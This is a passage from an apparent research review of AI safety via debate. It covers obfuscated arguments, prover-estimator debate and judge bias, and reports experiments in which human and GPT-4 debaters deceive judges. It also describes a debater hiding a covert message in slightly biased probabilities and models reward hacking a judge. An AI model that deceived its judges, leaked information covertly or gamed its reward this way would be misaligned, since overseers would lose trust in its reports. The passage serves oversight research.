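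Cross-examination doesn't help here, because this debater has no reason to change its story. It can commit to all 64 counts at the start, and they will add up. The example weakens both the claim that liars contradict themselves and the fallback claim that the judge will at least catch a false statement of fact.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

The counting trick is one case of an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters may know that there is a flaw without being able to find it. In Barnes and Christiano's method for making one, a debater defending a doubtful answer picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each of those two statements in the same way.

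Their logical version lets us check whether the result contradicts itself. Let $F$ be a false conclusion. The debater picks three unrelated statements, $A$, $B$ and $C$, each with a 50% chance of being true, and asserts four claims. The arrow means "if … then", and an arrow claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

| Claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| $B \Rightarrow A$ | $A$ is false and $B$ is true |
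| $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$ | $A$ and $B$ are both false |
| $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ | $A$ and $C$ are both true |
| $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ | $A$ is true and $C$ is false |

The first two claims together imply $A$, and the last two imply that $A$ leads to $F$, so all four together imply $F$. Exactly one of the four is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The claims are still consistent with one another, because all four would be true if $A$, $B$, $C$ and $F$ were true. Ten levels of splitting produce 1,024 claims, which are also consistent even though exactly one is false.

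Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a very large number that is known to have factors, although nobody has found them. An honest debater can show this with a test that detects composite numbers without factoring them. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify the false one would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the judge could probably see that searching for factors is much harder than checking the test.

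Their physics questions worried them more. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one for every question they had been studying. Honest arguments were also long. Two that they had written out less than halfway already contained about 30 claims each, and an error in any of many claims could have undermined the whole argument. The debaters' largest disagreement about any of the final claims was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. A judge would see hardly any contradiction there, since one debater calls the claim certain and the other calls it very likely.

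Knowing everything the other debater knows doesn't help. Barnes played both sides of one debate about water squirting from pipes. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that the dishonest argument, which relied on Bernoulli's principle, was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake even though she had made the argument herself.

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater could open a second debate about whether the argument is of this suspicious kind. The reply was that experts may recognise such arguments only by a feel developed by solving many physics problems, which they can't always justify to a judge. Another reader proposed that both sides write out their whole arguments first, so the honest debater could quote any contradiction or unsupported statement. Barnes and Christiano's side accepted that this works, but only for arguments short enough to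 write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is a serious restriction because the version of an argument a person can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the version an AI can judge is short.

There may also be consistent false cases that nobody designed. One commenter objected that most real disagreements are between worldviews, and that within a worldview each wrong belief comes with others that explain away the contradictions it would cause. A debater who sincerely argues from such a worldview would have an answer to every charge of inconsistency.

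Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only arguments in which a random search would find a flaw if there was one, because they are small or because they can survive a few errors.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* offers the main reply to this problem. In its protocol, the honest side only has to say how doubtful each step is, rather than find the flaw as it must in ordinary debate. The other side then has to show that the doubt is misplaced.

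The prover, Alice, answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator, Bob, states the probability that the true answer is yes. Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question down into a few subclaims. Bob gives a probability for each, and Alice picks one for the next round. There she assesses Bob's estimate and breaks the subclaim down in the same way. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

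Alice earns points when Bob's estimates conflict in the direction she predicted. Suppose Bob says a claim is 80% likely, then gives its subclaims probabilities that together imply 50%. Alice gains points if she called 80% too high and loses points if she called it too low. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces Bob's new estimates. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the number of points at stake rises each round. Alice also receives a small number of points at the start, depending on how closely Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

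Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob says that each has a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and she gains little by challenging it. If she obfuscates again in the next round, he will typically be off by one percentage point.

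The main theorem has two halves. Let $d$ be the number of rounds below the original question and $\rho$ a measure of how fragile the argument is. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is no more fragile than $\rho$, can expect at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ points whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice might use, honest or not, there is a Bob who holds her average to at most

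$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is right})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is an allowance that Bob can shrink by doing more computation. Alice therefore does best, up to that allowance, by answering correctly. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not the unlimited power that the original theory assumed.

The condition on fragility is called stability. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being misjudged, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of changing. The paper's example is the claim that most studies of a drug show it works. If two thirds of them do, overturning the majority means discrediting a quarter of the favourable ones, so $\rho$ is 4. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, $\rho$ is 100, because making one random step false gives each step only a 1% chance of error but always overturns the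 conclusion.

This condition protects honest provers. When it doesn't hold, Bob can still defeat a false argument, but he can also defeat a true argument that depends on a long chain of steps by doubting each step a little. The protocol rejects such arguments even when both debaters know they are right, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. The paper suggests that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in a form that software can check, and reserve probability estimates for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

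The guarantee also concerns average payoffs, so the judge may still be wrong about individual questions. Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so that number has to stay small. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure it describes for building him requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds him. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the definition of stability that had invalidated the main theorem.

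If Bob lies to an honest Alice in this protocol, he must either keep lying until the person catches him or return to the truth and contradict his earlier estimate. A dishonest Alice, however, may lose without ever contradicting herself. Prover-estimator debate therefore lets judges reward the truth when false arguments are consistent, but it doesn't make those arguments less consistent.

### A correct verdict with a hidden aim

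*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* considers a debater who wins with the right answer and uses the debate to convey something else. When debater B challenges a probability that debater A reports for the next bit of a computation, the judge estimates it independently and rules against A only if the two figures differ by more than a set tolerance. For a computation whose sensitivity to small errors is 1, the tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points.

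A can use this slack to hint at the answer to a second yes-or-no question that the judge never asked. It can report every probability slightly too high if the answer is yes and slightly too low if it is no. Each report passes, A keeps its chance of winning, and the hint becomes clearer with every round. The paper shows that the information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of the bias, until the answer is fully disclosed.

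This result shows that an absence of contradictions reveals little about whether a debater has another aim. It doesn't weaken the claim that a debater with a false answer will contradict itself, since the answer here is correct, or the claim that the judge will identify the right answer. The paper's partial remedy is a kind of consistency check in which the opponent looks across several rounds for errors that persist in one direction. This makes the strategy harder to use but gives the judge more work, and the paper claims protection only against this way of leaking information.

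### Errors that judges share

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Voudouris et al., 2026) separately argues that average accuracy is not enough and that judges need to be reliable in the worst case, on whatever claims a debater could steer them towards.

Suppose a judge is right about 95% of the claims on which a debate might end. If the last claim were chosen at random, the judge would be wrong 5% of the time. A dishonest debater who knows which claims fool the judge will try to end on one of them, and could win much more often than that. The danger is greatest when the same debater controls where the debate goes next, as Alice does in prover-estimator debate.

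More judges help only if they make different mistakes. If seven judges are each independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right 71% of the time. On a question where a shared bias lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 29% of the time. Voudouris and colleagues also predict that larger panels won't correct a shared bias.

The bias might be in the style as much as in the facts. A questionnaire in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) asks people which kinds of biased argument they noticed in a debate about which of two suspects was guilty. The options include using far more words than necessary, borrowing professional-sounding jargon, and organising every reply around the facts stated at the opening. A debater can do all of these without saying anything false.

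*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* defines the correct answer as the one that follows from human judgments of the smallest steps, so if people consistently misjudge a step, their mistake counts as the truth under the paper's theorem. The paper lists systematic human error among the problems that future protocols need to solve.

Judge error can affect whether a liar contradicts itself, as well as whether the judge notices. In the theory behind cross-examination, a liar contradicts itself because it has no better option. If it can settle on a false statement that the judge will check and accept, it has no need to contradict itself.

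## Experiments with human debaters

Researchers can assign people a false answer to defend and check whether they contradict themselves. Three experiments by overlapping teams at New York University come close to such a test. All three use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words.

### Arguments that nobody had to defend

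In the earliest experiment, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read a story and argue for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument could be at most 500 characters long, with up to three short snippets of the text as support. Judges then had 90 seconds to pick an answer using the story alone, the story and snippets, or the story, snippets and arguments. They were most accurate with the snippets but no arguments. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments, but their mistrust was unrelated to their accuracy.

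The writers in this experiment never responded to one another. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments and gave new judges five minutes per decision. Under the first payment scheme, judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time when they saw only the story and snippets, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

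Some of these judges were already looking for contradictions. When asked after a pilot round how they decided, they mostly described looking for the argument that "made the most sense" and watching for "logical inconsistencies". Several also said they preferred the option with the more detailed answers, though a liar can easily supply detail. But the design gave them few contradictions to find, because newly hired writers attacked the opposing argument and never had to defend one of their own. These writers therefore didn't have to keep a later statement consistent with an earlier one.

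Parrish and colleagues also rated the writing for four of the stories on a ten-point scale. Opening arguments averaged 7.2 for wrong answers and 7.5 for correct ones. The gap was wider for counter-arguments, which averaged 7.1 and 7.9. Writers defending a wrong answer sometimes lied or took facts out of context, while those defending the correct one tended to point to the relevant facts. This hints that a wrong answer gets harder to defend when the writer has to respond to the argument for the correct one. However, the raters had read the stories and could usually tell which answer was right, which may have affected their scores.

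### Making debaters answer for what they say

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, who could ask questions and continue the debate for as many rounds as seemed worthwhile. A debater who lied therefore always risked having to defend the lie in another round. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, were 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student with experience of Jewish legal argument.

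Each debater's speech was limited to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotation, and consultants got twice as much. The debaters wrote their opening speeches at the same time, partly so that the incorrect debater had to commit to a story without first seeing the correct debater's speech. The software held back each speech until both were ready, because incorrect debaters often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed which debater was incorrect.

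Judges stated how likely they thought each answer was after every round. A judge who asked for $t$ further rounds and finished with probability $p$ on the correct answer received the score

$$S=\log_2 p-0.05t.$$

Judges get the best expected score by reporting their real degree of confidence, and each extra round costs them a little.

Between February and August 2023, Michael and colleagues ran 413 sessions. In some of them, OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant, but the judges were always people.

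| Setting | Sessions | Average rounds | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 2.7 | 84% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 74% |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 3.8 | 78% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 80% |

The ten-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after adjusting for differences between judges). The consultancies also started months later than the debates, with a somewhat different mix of participants. Some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even someone who knew the whole story would have scored about 92.5%. Obfuscated arguments, which had worried the team that ran the physics debates, were not a significant problem in these sessions.

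Missing evidence could account for the whole advantage of debate. Michael and colleagues labelled the causes of judges' mistakes in the human sessions, allowing more than one label per session. Their percentages fit 24 misjudged debates and 25 misjudged consultancies. In 52% of the misjudged consultancies, or 13 of the 25, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. If judges had been right in those 13 sessions, their accuracy in human consultancy would have been about 88%, which is higher than in debate. Consultants can leave out evidence without contradicting themselves, so debate might have beaten consultancy by as much as it did even if every false story had been consistent.

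One judge did extract the evidence. In the story "Muck Man", people called "changelings" have their bodies altered to survive on other planets, and the question was what the main benefit of becoming one is. The correct answer was efficient labour and reduced prison sentences, but the consultant had to defend superhuman powers. When the judge asked whether changelings usually wanted the change, the consultant replied that it was always voluntary. The judge kept asking for text that the consultant had skipped, and eventually received the clause "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". After nine speeches by the consultant, the judge finished at 90% for the correct answer and complained about "dodginess around the quotes".

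The consultant's two statements are compatible, since people can volunteer for something that few of them want. The judge was responding to evasion. Michael and colleagues say this outcome was atypical of consultancies on difficult questions.

### Skilled and unskilled liars

Human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived the judge in 40% of sessions, while GPT-4 consultants did so in only 13%. Judges were also more accurate when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). This looks like good evidence that judges can tell from the argument itself that an answer is false, at least when the liar is unskilled.

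As a possible explanation, Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who catches GPT-4 in a badly executed lie, or gets it to argue convincingly for the other answer, has a strong sign that its assigned answer is wrong. When GPT-4 defends the right answer, the judge sees no such sign and may go on doubting that answer. This is a conjecture, and they didn't measure how many sessions contained an exposed lie. The explanation also covers two kinds of failure, since a model that makes a compelling case for the other answer when the judge asks for one has come closer to a self-defeating argument than to a self-contradiction.

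The participants developed advice in regular feedback sessions, and it mostly concerns self-defeating arguments. They recommended asking an AI about the other answer because it would often give itself away. They also suggested asking for a summary of the whole story, since a model defending a wrong answer might reveal the right one. They considered quotations unrelated to the model's claims another warning sign. Only one tip, about consultants in general, mentions contradiction. Participants advised asking about passages a consultant had not covered, because having to explain them might force a dishonest consultant into a contradiction.

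Judges were also less likely to believe a GPT-4 consultant than a human one, whichever answer the consultant defended. Assuming half the consultants were correct, an overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges believed about 88% of the correct human consultants.

| Consultant | Judge believed it when incorrect | Judge believed it when correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 40% | about 88% | 48 points |
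| GPT-4 | 13% | 74% | 61 points |

As in the earlier calculation, accuracy is one half plus half the difference. Judges were better at telling correct from incorrect consultants when they faced GPT-4, but by less than one might infer from the fall from 40% to 13%, because some of that fall came from general distrust, which made judges less accurate when GPT-4 was defending the right answer. The samples are also small. If the 76 GPT-4 consultancies were split evenly, 87% and 74% correspond to 33 and 28 sessions out of 38, and a gap of five sessions could be due to chance.

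Michael and colleagues published five randomly chosen GPT-4 consultancies, two of which ended in the wrong verdict. In one of those two, on the story "Out of the Iron Womb!", GPT-4 correctly maintained that the reader never finds out why a murderer wants to kill a character called Bo. No quotation could prove that the motive is missing from the story. The judge found it suspicious that GPT-4 gave evidence only when asked, and ended up 99% confident in the wrong answer. This fits the conjecture that a judge's doubt persists when there is no lie to find.

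The other transcript is harder to reconcile with it. "The Spy in the Elevator" takes place in a sealed tower block after a nuclear war. GPT-4, as the consultant, had to argue that a man never leaves the building because he is locked in, when the correct answer is that he is afraid of radiation. It told the judge that fear of radiation was not the reason. When the judge asked for a summary, GPT-4 described the building as "isolated due to post-war radiation fears". The judge objected that this conceded a role for radiation. GPT-4 replied that radiation was only background, and that a spy had trapped the man on the day in question. The judge asked a few more questions, accepted the explanation, and finished at 80% for the wrong answer.

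Adding a second GPT-4 debater did not make judges more accurate. Their accuracy was 78% in GPT-4 debates and 80% in GPT-4 consultancies, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 debaters repeated 35% of their quoted material from earlier in the same debate, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges also rated them 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with their opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. A debater that doesn't engage with a false case is unlikely to make the opponent arguing it contradict itself.

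In a debate on the story "Lex", for example, one GPT-4 debater claimed that a factory needed only one engineer at a control panel. As support, it quoted the owner's remark that "the entire control of the operation was slipping from my grasp". Neither its opponent nor the judge pointed out that the quote did not match the claim. The judge voted against the claim because the debater's next speech seemed to contain no evidence.

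GPT-4 is now an old model, and Michael and colleagues already suspected that its training to be helpful and honest had made it a poor liar. Their human consultants deceived judges three times as often as GPT-4 did and are a better guide to skilled deception. Later experiments, including those in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), still hide the story from the judge but use stronger or specially trained model debaters.

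### When the correct debater says something false

Debaters arguing for the correct answer sometimes said false things too. Michael and colleagues list this as one of the causes in about two of the 24 human debates that judges got wrong (8%), where the opponent exposed the false statement. Two of their published transcripts fit this description.

In the story "Jupiter's Joke", a court sends a prisoner to bargain with the scorpion-like inhabitants of Jupiter. Debater B had the correct answer, that the scorpions are less dangerous than people thought. In an early speech, B said that some stolen emeralds were already on Jupiter. Debater A quoted a passage in which a patrol picks them up on Mars. B admitted reading the story too quickly but argued that the mistake did not affect the question.

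The judge asked B to reconcile this "lie" with the rest of the case, and B admitted the mistake again. The judge then wrote that B had been "caught in a flat-out lie" for the second time and that this alone was enough to vote for A. The judge may have been counting a quotation about the scorpions being "not ferocious", which the judge had earlier called disingenuous, as the first lie. The debate ended with the judge 90% confident in the wrong answer.

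B's two statements about the emeralds cannot both be true. A researcher who counted every contradiction would have to count this one against B, the correct debater, even though it was an honest correction. B could have avoided the contradiction by sticking to the false claim, but A's quotation would still have shown the claim was wrong.

In the debate on "Stalemate in Space", the debater arguing for the correct answer lied about who shot Evelyn's father and stuck to the lie, consistently blaming another woman in three successive speeches. After the first speech, the judge gave the correct answer a 75% chance. The opponent defeated the lie without finding a contradiction in it, by quoting lines suggesting that only Evelyn and an officer called Perat were on the balcony where the shooting took place. The liar could not show that anyone else was there, and the judge's confidence fell.

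Candour can also reduce a judge's trust in a debater. In a consultancy on "The Soul Eaters", a human consultant with the correct answer said, without being asked, that part of the rival answer was true. The judge's confidence in the consultant's answer dropped from 67% to 41% while the consultant tried to explain the difference. It rose to 90% after the consultant apologised for a confusing "attempt to be fair" and restated the argument.

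### The rule that judges made for themselves

Michael and colleagues dropped the original rule against lies because debaters can make honest mistakes and judges often can't tell whether a debater has lied. They also wanted to see what norms would develop without a fixed rule. They told judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, and to treat a falsehood as one piece of evidence.

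Judges developed a strict norm anyway, and typically voted strongly against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. This sometimes hurt the correct side. In the "Jupiter's Joke" debate, the judge treated a misreading as a lie and gave it far more weight than its relevance to the question justified. Michael and colleagues also mention cases where the incorrect debater persuaded the judge that the correct one had lied.

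They expect the norm to become more useful as debaters improve, presumably because better debaters will make fewer honest mistakes. But better debaters should also be more careful when defending a wrong answer. If both sides slip less often, the difference in how often they slip could shrink, and the judge would gain less from punishing exposed lies.

### Contradictions that nobody counted

The experiment cannot show how often each side contradicted itself, because Michael and colleagues labelled errors only in sessions where the judge was wrong. These included 24 debates, and they did not code the other roughly 130. Their table therefore includes errors that made the correct debater lose, but it leaves out any debate in which the incorrect debater contradicted themselves, the opponent pointed this out, and the judge chose the correct answer.

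The table shows that correct debaters said something false and had it exposed in at least two of 154 debates, or 1.3%. The real figure could be much higher, since judges may have forgiven other mistakes and voted correctly. There is no comparable figure for incorrect debaters.

None of the labels covers cases where the judge overlooked a contradiction by the incorrect debater. The closest is inattentiveness, where the judge missed a clear argument from the correct debater. Michael and colleagues applied it to nine of the 24 debates that judges got wrong (38%), and some of the missed arguments may have been about contradictions. In 25% of the 24, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater had to defend an opening speech. The two groups may overlap because some debates received more than one label.

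Michael and colleagues published a random sample of five human debates, which give some idea of what judges acted on. Judges got four of them right. In one, the incorrect debater never quoted anything to show that a grandfather had bought an asteroid. In another, the judge reasoned that a man in a prison cell was unlikely to feel excited. A third judge said that the incorrect debater's own evidence supported the other side, and a fourth was tired of the debate and annoyed by the incorrect debater's emojis. None of these four judges mentioned a self-contradiction. In the fifth debate, "Jupiter's Joke", the judge punished the correct debater for a false statement that the debater had already withdrawn.

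Five debates are far too few to estimate a rate of contradiction for either side. But Michael and colleagues have released their data, so someone could count the contradictions on both sides in all 154 human debates, including those the judge got right.

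## Experiments with language models as debaters

Researchers can generate many debates between language models, so these should be a good place to count contradictions on each side. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) counts the words and quotations in each model's arguments, but it doesn't count contradictions or compare the correct side with the incorrect one. The main results of later experiments, in which researchers trained models to debate, don't include a count of contradictions either.

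These experiments do report how often each side won, but that is only indirect evidence, since the correct side would also win more often if it had better quotations to choose from.

### The correct side's advantage

Khan and colleagues used stories from QuALITY, the collection also used for the human debates, and again hid the story from the judge but verified the debaters' quotations. Two copies of a model argued for three rounds, one for the correct answer and one for the most tempting wrong answer. In the main comparison, the debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, now a very old model, and each wrote 16 drafts of every speech. Another copy, which could not see the story, picked the draft it rated most likely to persuade a judge, a method called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of drafts.

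| Judge | Accuracy with the question only | Accuracy in consultancy | Accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The human judges' confidence was also informative. In debates where they could not question the debaters, they were at least 75% confident in their answers to 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were right.

Because each debater faced a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy is also the correct side's win rate. Suppose self-contradiction had been the only cue and judges had followed the crude rule from the first section, voting against a debater if only that debater contradicted itself. For judges to reach 76% accuracy, the incorrect side would have to contradict itself at a rate 52 percentage points higher than the correct side, and for 88% the gap would have to be 76 points.

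Khan and colleagues list the common faults in the debaters' arguments: repeated quotations, quotations that did not match the story, missed evidence, and "inadvertently supporting the opposition's stance". The last is the closest to self-contradiction, but they don't say which side did it more often.

They also tested whether the correct side's advantage survives when debaters become more persuasive. They built 20 debaters from four models, using different amounts of selection and revision, and ran a tournament in which paired debaters argued each question twice, swapping sides. From the results they calculated Elo ratings, a measure of skill borrowed from chess. A debater rated $E_1$ beats one rated $E_2$ with probability

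$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}},$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. Each debater received one rating for arguing correct answers and another for arguing incorrect ones. Debaters did better with correct answers, and the gap between the two ratings was larger for the more persuasive debaters.

In consultancy, optimisation had the opposite effect. Best-of-N selection helped incorrect consultants more than correct ones, and judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that safety training had already made the models good at defending correct answers and bad at defending wrong ones, so incorrect consultants gained more when selection let them explore deceptive approaches.

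The contrast between debate and consultancy is hard to reconcile with the idea that contradictions expose false cases. The judge can see a consultant's contradictions as well as a debater's, so they should have protected the judge in consultancy too. One possible explanation is that an opponent forces out contradictions that a consultant never has to make. Another is that the consultancy judge was too ready to agree with consultants to act on the contradictions it saw. The second explanation has some support, since *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that this judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time.

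### What selection does to contradictions

Best-of-N selection can discard contradictory drafts along with badly written ones. Suppose that 30% of the drafts for a false answer contradict an earlier speech, that the drafts are independent, and that the selecting model always prefers a draft without a contradiction. With 16 drafts per speech, only about one chosen speech in 230 million would contain a contradiction. Even if 80% of the drafts were contradictory, only about 3% of the chosen speeches would be. The correct side's rate would also fall to almost nothing, so the difference between the two sides' rates would nearly disappear.

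The result is different if the opponent has made the false side commit itself so fully that 99% of its drafts contain a contradiction. Then 85% of the chosen speeches still will, while a correct debater who contradicts itself in half of its drafts will almost always have one without a contradiction to choose. Selection would then widen the gap in contradictions between the two sides, as the theory behind cross-examination would predict. These figures exaggerate both effects, because real drafts by one model share mistakes and the selecting model will miss some contradictions.

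The correct side's advantage grew with persuasiveness. Either the opponents were very effective at making debaters with false cases commit to specific claims, or the advantage came mostly from something other than contradictions.

The evidence on longer debates is mixed. Khan and colleagues found that the selecting model rated the incorrect side's drafts lower from round to round, as one would expect if earlier statements were starting to constrain it. But when they extended debates to as many as six rounds, the model judges did not become more accurate. The weaker judges became less accurate after the second round, which Khan and colleagues took to mean that incorrect debaters grow more persuasive as debates go on.

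Some human judges could comment after each round, so they could have asked a debater to reconcile two statements. They were exactly as accurate as judges who only read a finished transcript.

### Quotations mattered more

Khan and colleagues also varied what the debaters could show the judge. A model judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate when it saw quotations and arguments, and least accurate when it saw only arguments. Without quotations, the judge has little to judge by except whether each story makes sense and is consistent, and the incorrect side could lie more easily in that condition.

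The human judges relied on quotations as well. In a survey during an earlier stage of the work, 81% of respondents said they decided mostly on the basis of quotes. When judges picked the wrong answer in a debate, poor choice of quotations by the correct debater was a cause 67% of the time, and failure to respond adequately to the opponent was a cause 26% of the time. When judges reached the wrong verdict in a consultancy, they had failed to extract key evidence from an incorrect consultant 74% of the time. Contradiction is not among the listed causes, but Khan and colleagues, like Michael and colleagues before them, labelled only wrong verdicts.

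In a separate experiment with weaker debaters, human judges found the consultants less convincing but were also less accurate in debates. A weak model defending a wrong answer faces an equally weak opponent, which may not find the quotation that would show the answer is wrong.

Khan and colleagues warn that it is unclear whether debate would work with models that are willing and able to deceive, because all of their main debaters had safety training that encourages honesty. The GPT-4 consultants of 2023 rarely fooled human judges, which raises the same doubt. Khan and colleagues also warn that without verified quotations, an incorrect debater could invent an alternative story in which its answer is right. Such a story could be perfectly consistent, and a judge who can't read the original could not discover that it was invented.

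### Debaters who concede

Some models lose debates because their arguments reveal that their own answer is wrong. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when they had to defend the incorrect answer. This was rarer with QuALITY, because a long story contains quotations that can make a tempting wrong answer look right. It was a bigger problem with exam-style questions, where a model may have to construct a proof of something false and then acknowledge the error it introduced.

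Concession rates also depended on small details. One minor rewording of the consultants' instructions caused concessions on an extra 3% of questions. Concessions also became more common when a second model criticised each draft, since its feedback to the incorrect side could include requests for evidence that did not exist. A small project in 2024 found that different prompting removed most self-defeating arguments from a model's answers to algebra questions.

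Concessions can make a debate look far more informative than it is. If the incorrect debater concedes in 30% of debates and the judge is right in 70% of the others, overall accuracy is 79%. If the debater stops conceding, accuracy falls to 70%, although the judge is no worse at detecting lies. Khan and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model always concedes when assigned the incorrect answer, so the judge is always right but the method is useless. They therefore advise researchers to optimize debaters for win rate on both sides rather than for judge accuracy.

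Concessions would also distort a count of contradictions, because a coder could easily record a contradiction when a model argues for a wrong answer and then concedes.

### Defending what a model does not believe

The experiments on QuALITY can't separate the difficulty of lying from the difficulty of defending a wrong answer. To study belief on its own, Carro and colleagues used questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each of 300 questions five times. They then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which every model's view stayed the same. Each model then debated both for and against its own view, with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge.

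All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended what they believed. They were also more persuasive in consultancy when they did so, which means the effect didn't depend on an opponent.

A second test seemed to show the reverse. Carro and colleagues asked GPT-5-chat to compare single arguments that each of the four models had written for and against its own view. For all four, GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to cite more evidence, and they attacked the opponent more.

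Both results can be true because they measure different things. GPT-5-chat saw isolated arguments, so it could not notice whether a model's third speech contradicted its first. Three well-written speeches can still add up to a weak case. This would fit the hope that insincere cases contradict themselves, but the experiment did not check whether they did.

The judge's own opinions could be a simpler explanation. In the debates where both sides wrote simultaneously, Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever model was defending it. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs probably had a substantial effect. If a debater and the judge agreed on a hypothetical 80% of the questions, and the judge's favoured answer won 84.5% of the time, the debater would win about 71% of debates when defending its own view ($0.80 \times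 0.845 + 0.20 \times 0.155$) and 29% when arguing against it. This calculation does not depend on the quality or consistency of the arguments.

Carro and colleagues suggest another explanation, drawn from research on people. Lying takes mental effort and often leads to longer, more elaborate stories, which a reader may mistake for better ones. They say it is unclear how far this applies to AI systems, but they still take the Elo result as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. That conclusion seems too strong, because the judge may have shared the debaters' views.

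### Training debaters to win

Training changes how a model writes, rather than only selecting the best of what it already writes. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on two-round debates about QuALITY stories. The model wrote alternative versions of a speech, and training pushed it towards the version that left the judge more confident in the answer the model was assigned. It practised arguing for both correct and incorrect answers.

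The trained model beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when the trained model debated a copy of itself than when the starting version did, so training had helped the correct side slightly more than the incorrect side. The most visible change was that the trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story.

Arnesen and colleagues also trained the model as a consultant, and it learned to repeat itself. By the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. This repetition did not make the judge more accurate, but it is an effective way to avoid self-contradiction because it leaves the judge no differing statements to compare.

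Arnesen and colleagues then tested how much the debaters' replies to each other helped the judge. In one condition, the judge read speeches by two consultants side by side, each defending a different answer without having seen the other's speeches. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% in debates. Single-round debates, in which nobody could reply, were as informative as two-round debates. If the debaters were forcing contradictions out of each other, the judge gained very little from it. However, each debater gets only one reply in a two-round debate, and an 8-billion-parameter model may not be good at cross-questioning. The researchers can't tell whether the replies were poor or the judge ignored good ones.

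Experiments in 2026 moved from stories to mathematics and let the debater choose its own answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one player solves a problem and the other, the critic, argues that the solution is wrong. A single model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family plays both roles, and a smaller Gemini model judges. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task well, in this case by convincing the judge of a wrong answer. When Kenton and colleagues trained the solver without a critic, its scores kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the training used the known correct answers in place of a judge.

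Replies helped more here than in the QuALITY debates, at least with a weak judge. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, its verdicts were more reliable if the solver could answer the critic. They found no benefit from the extra turn with the normal judge.

### Whether training removes the contradictions

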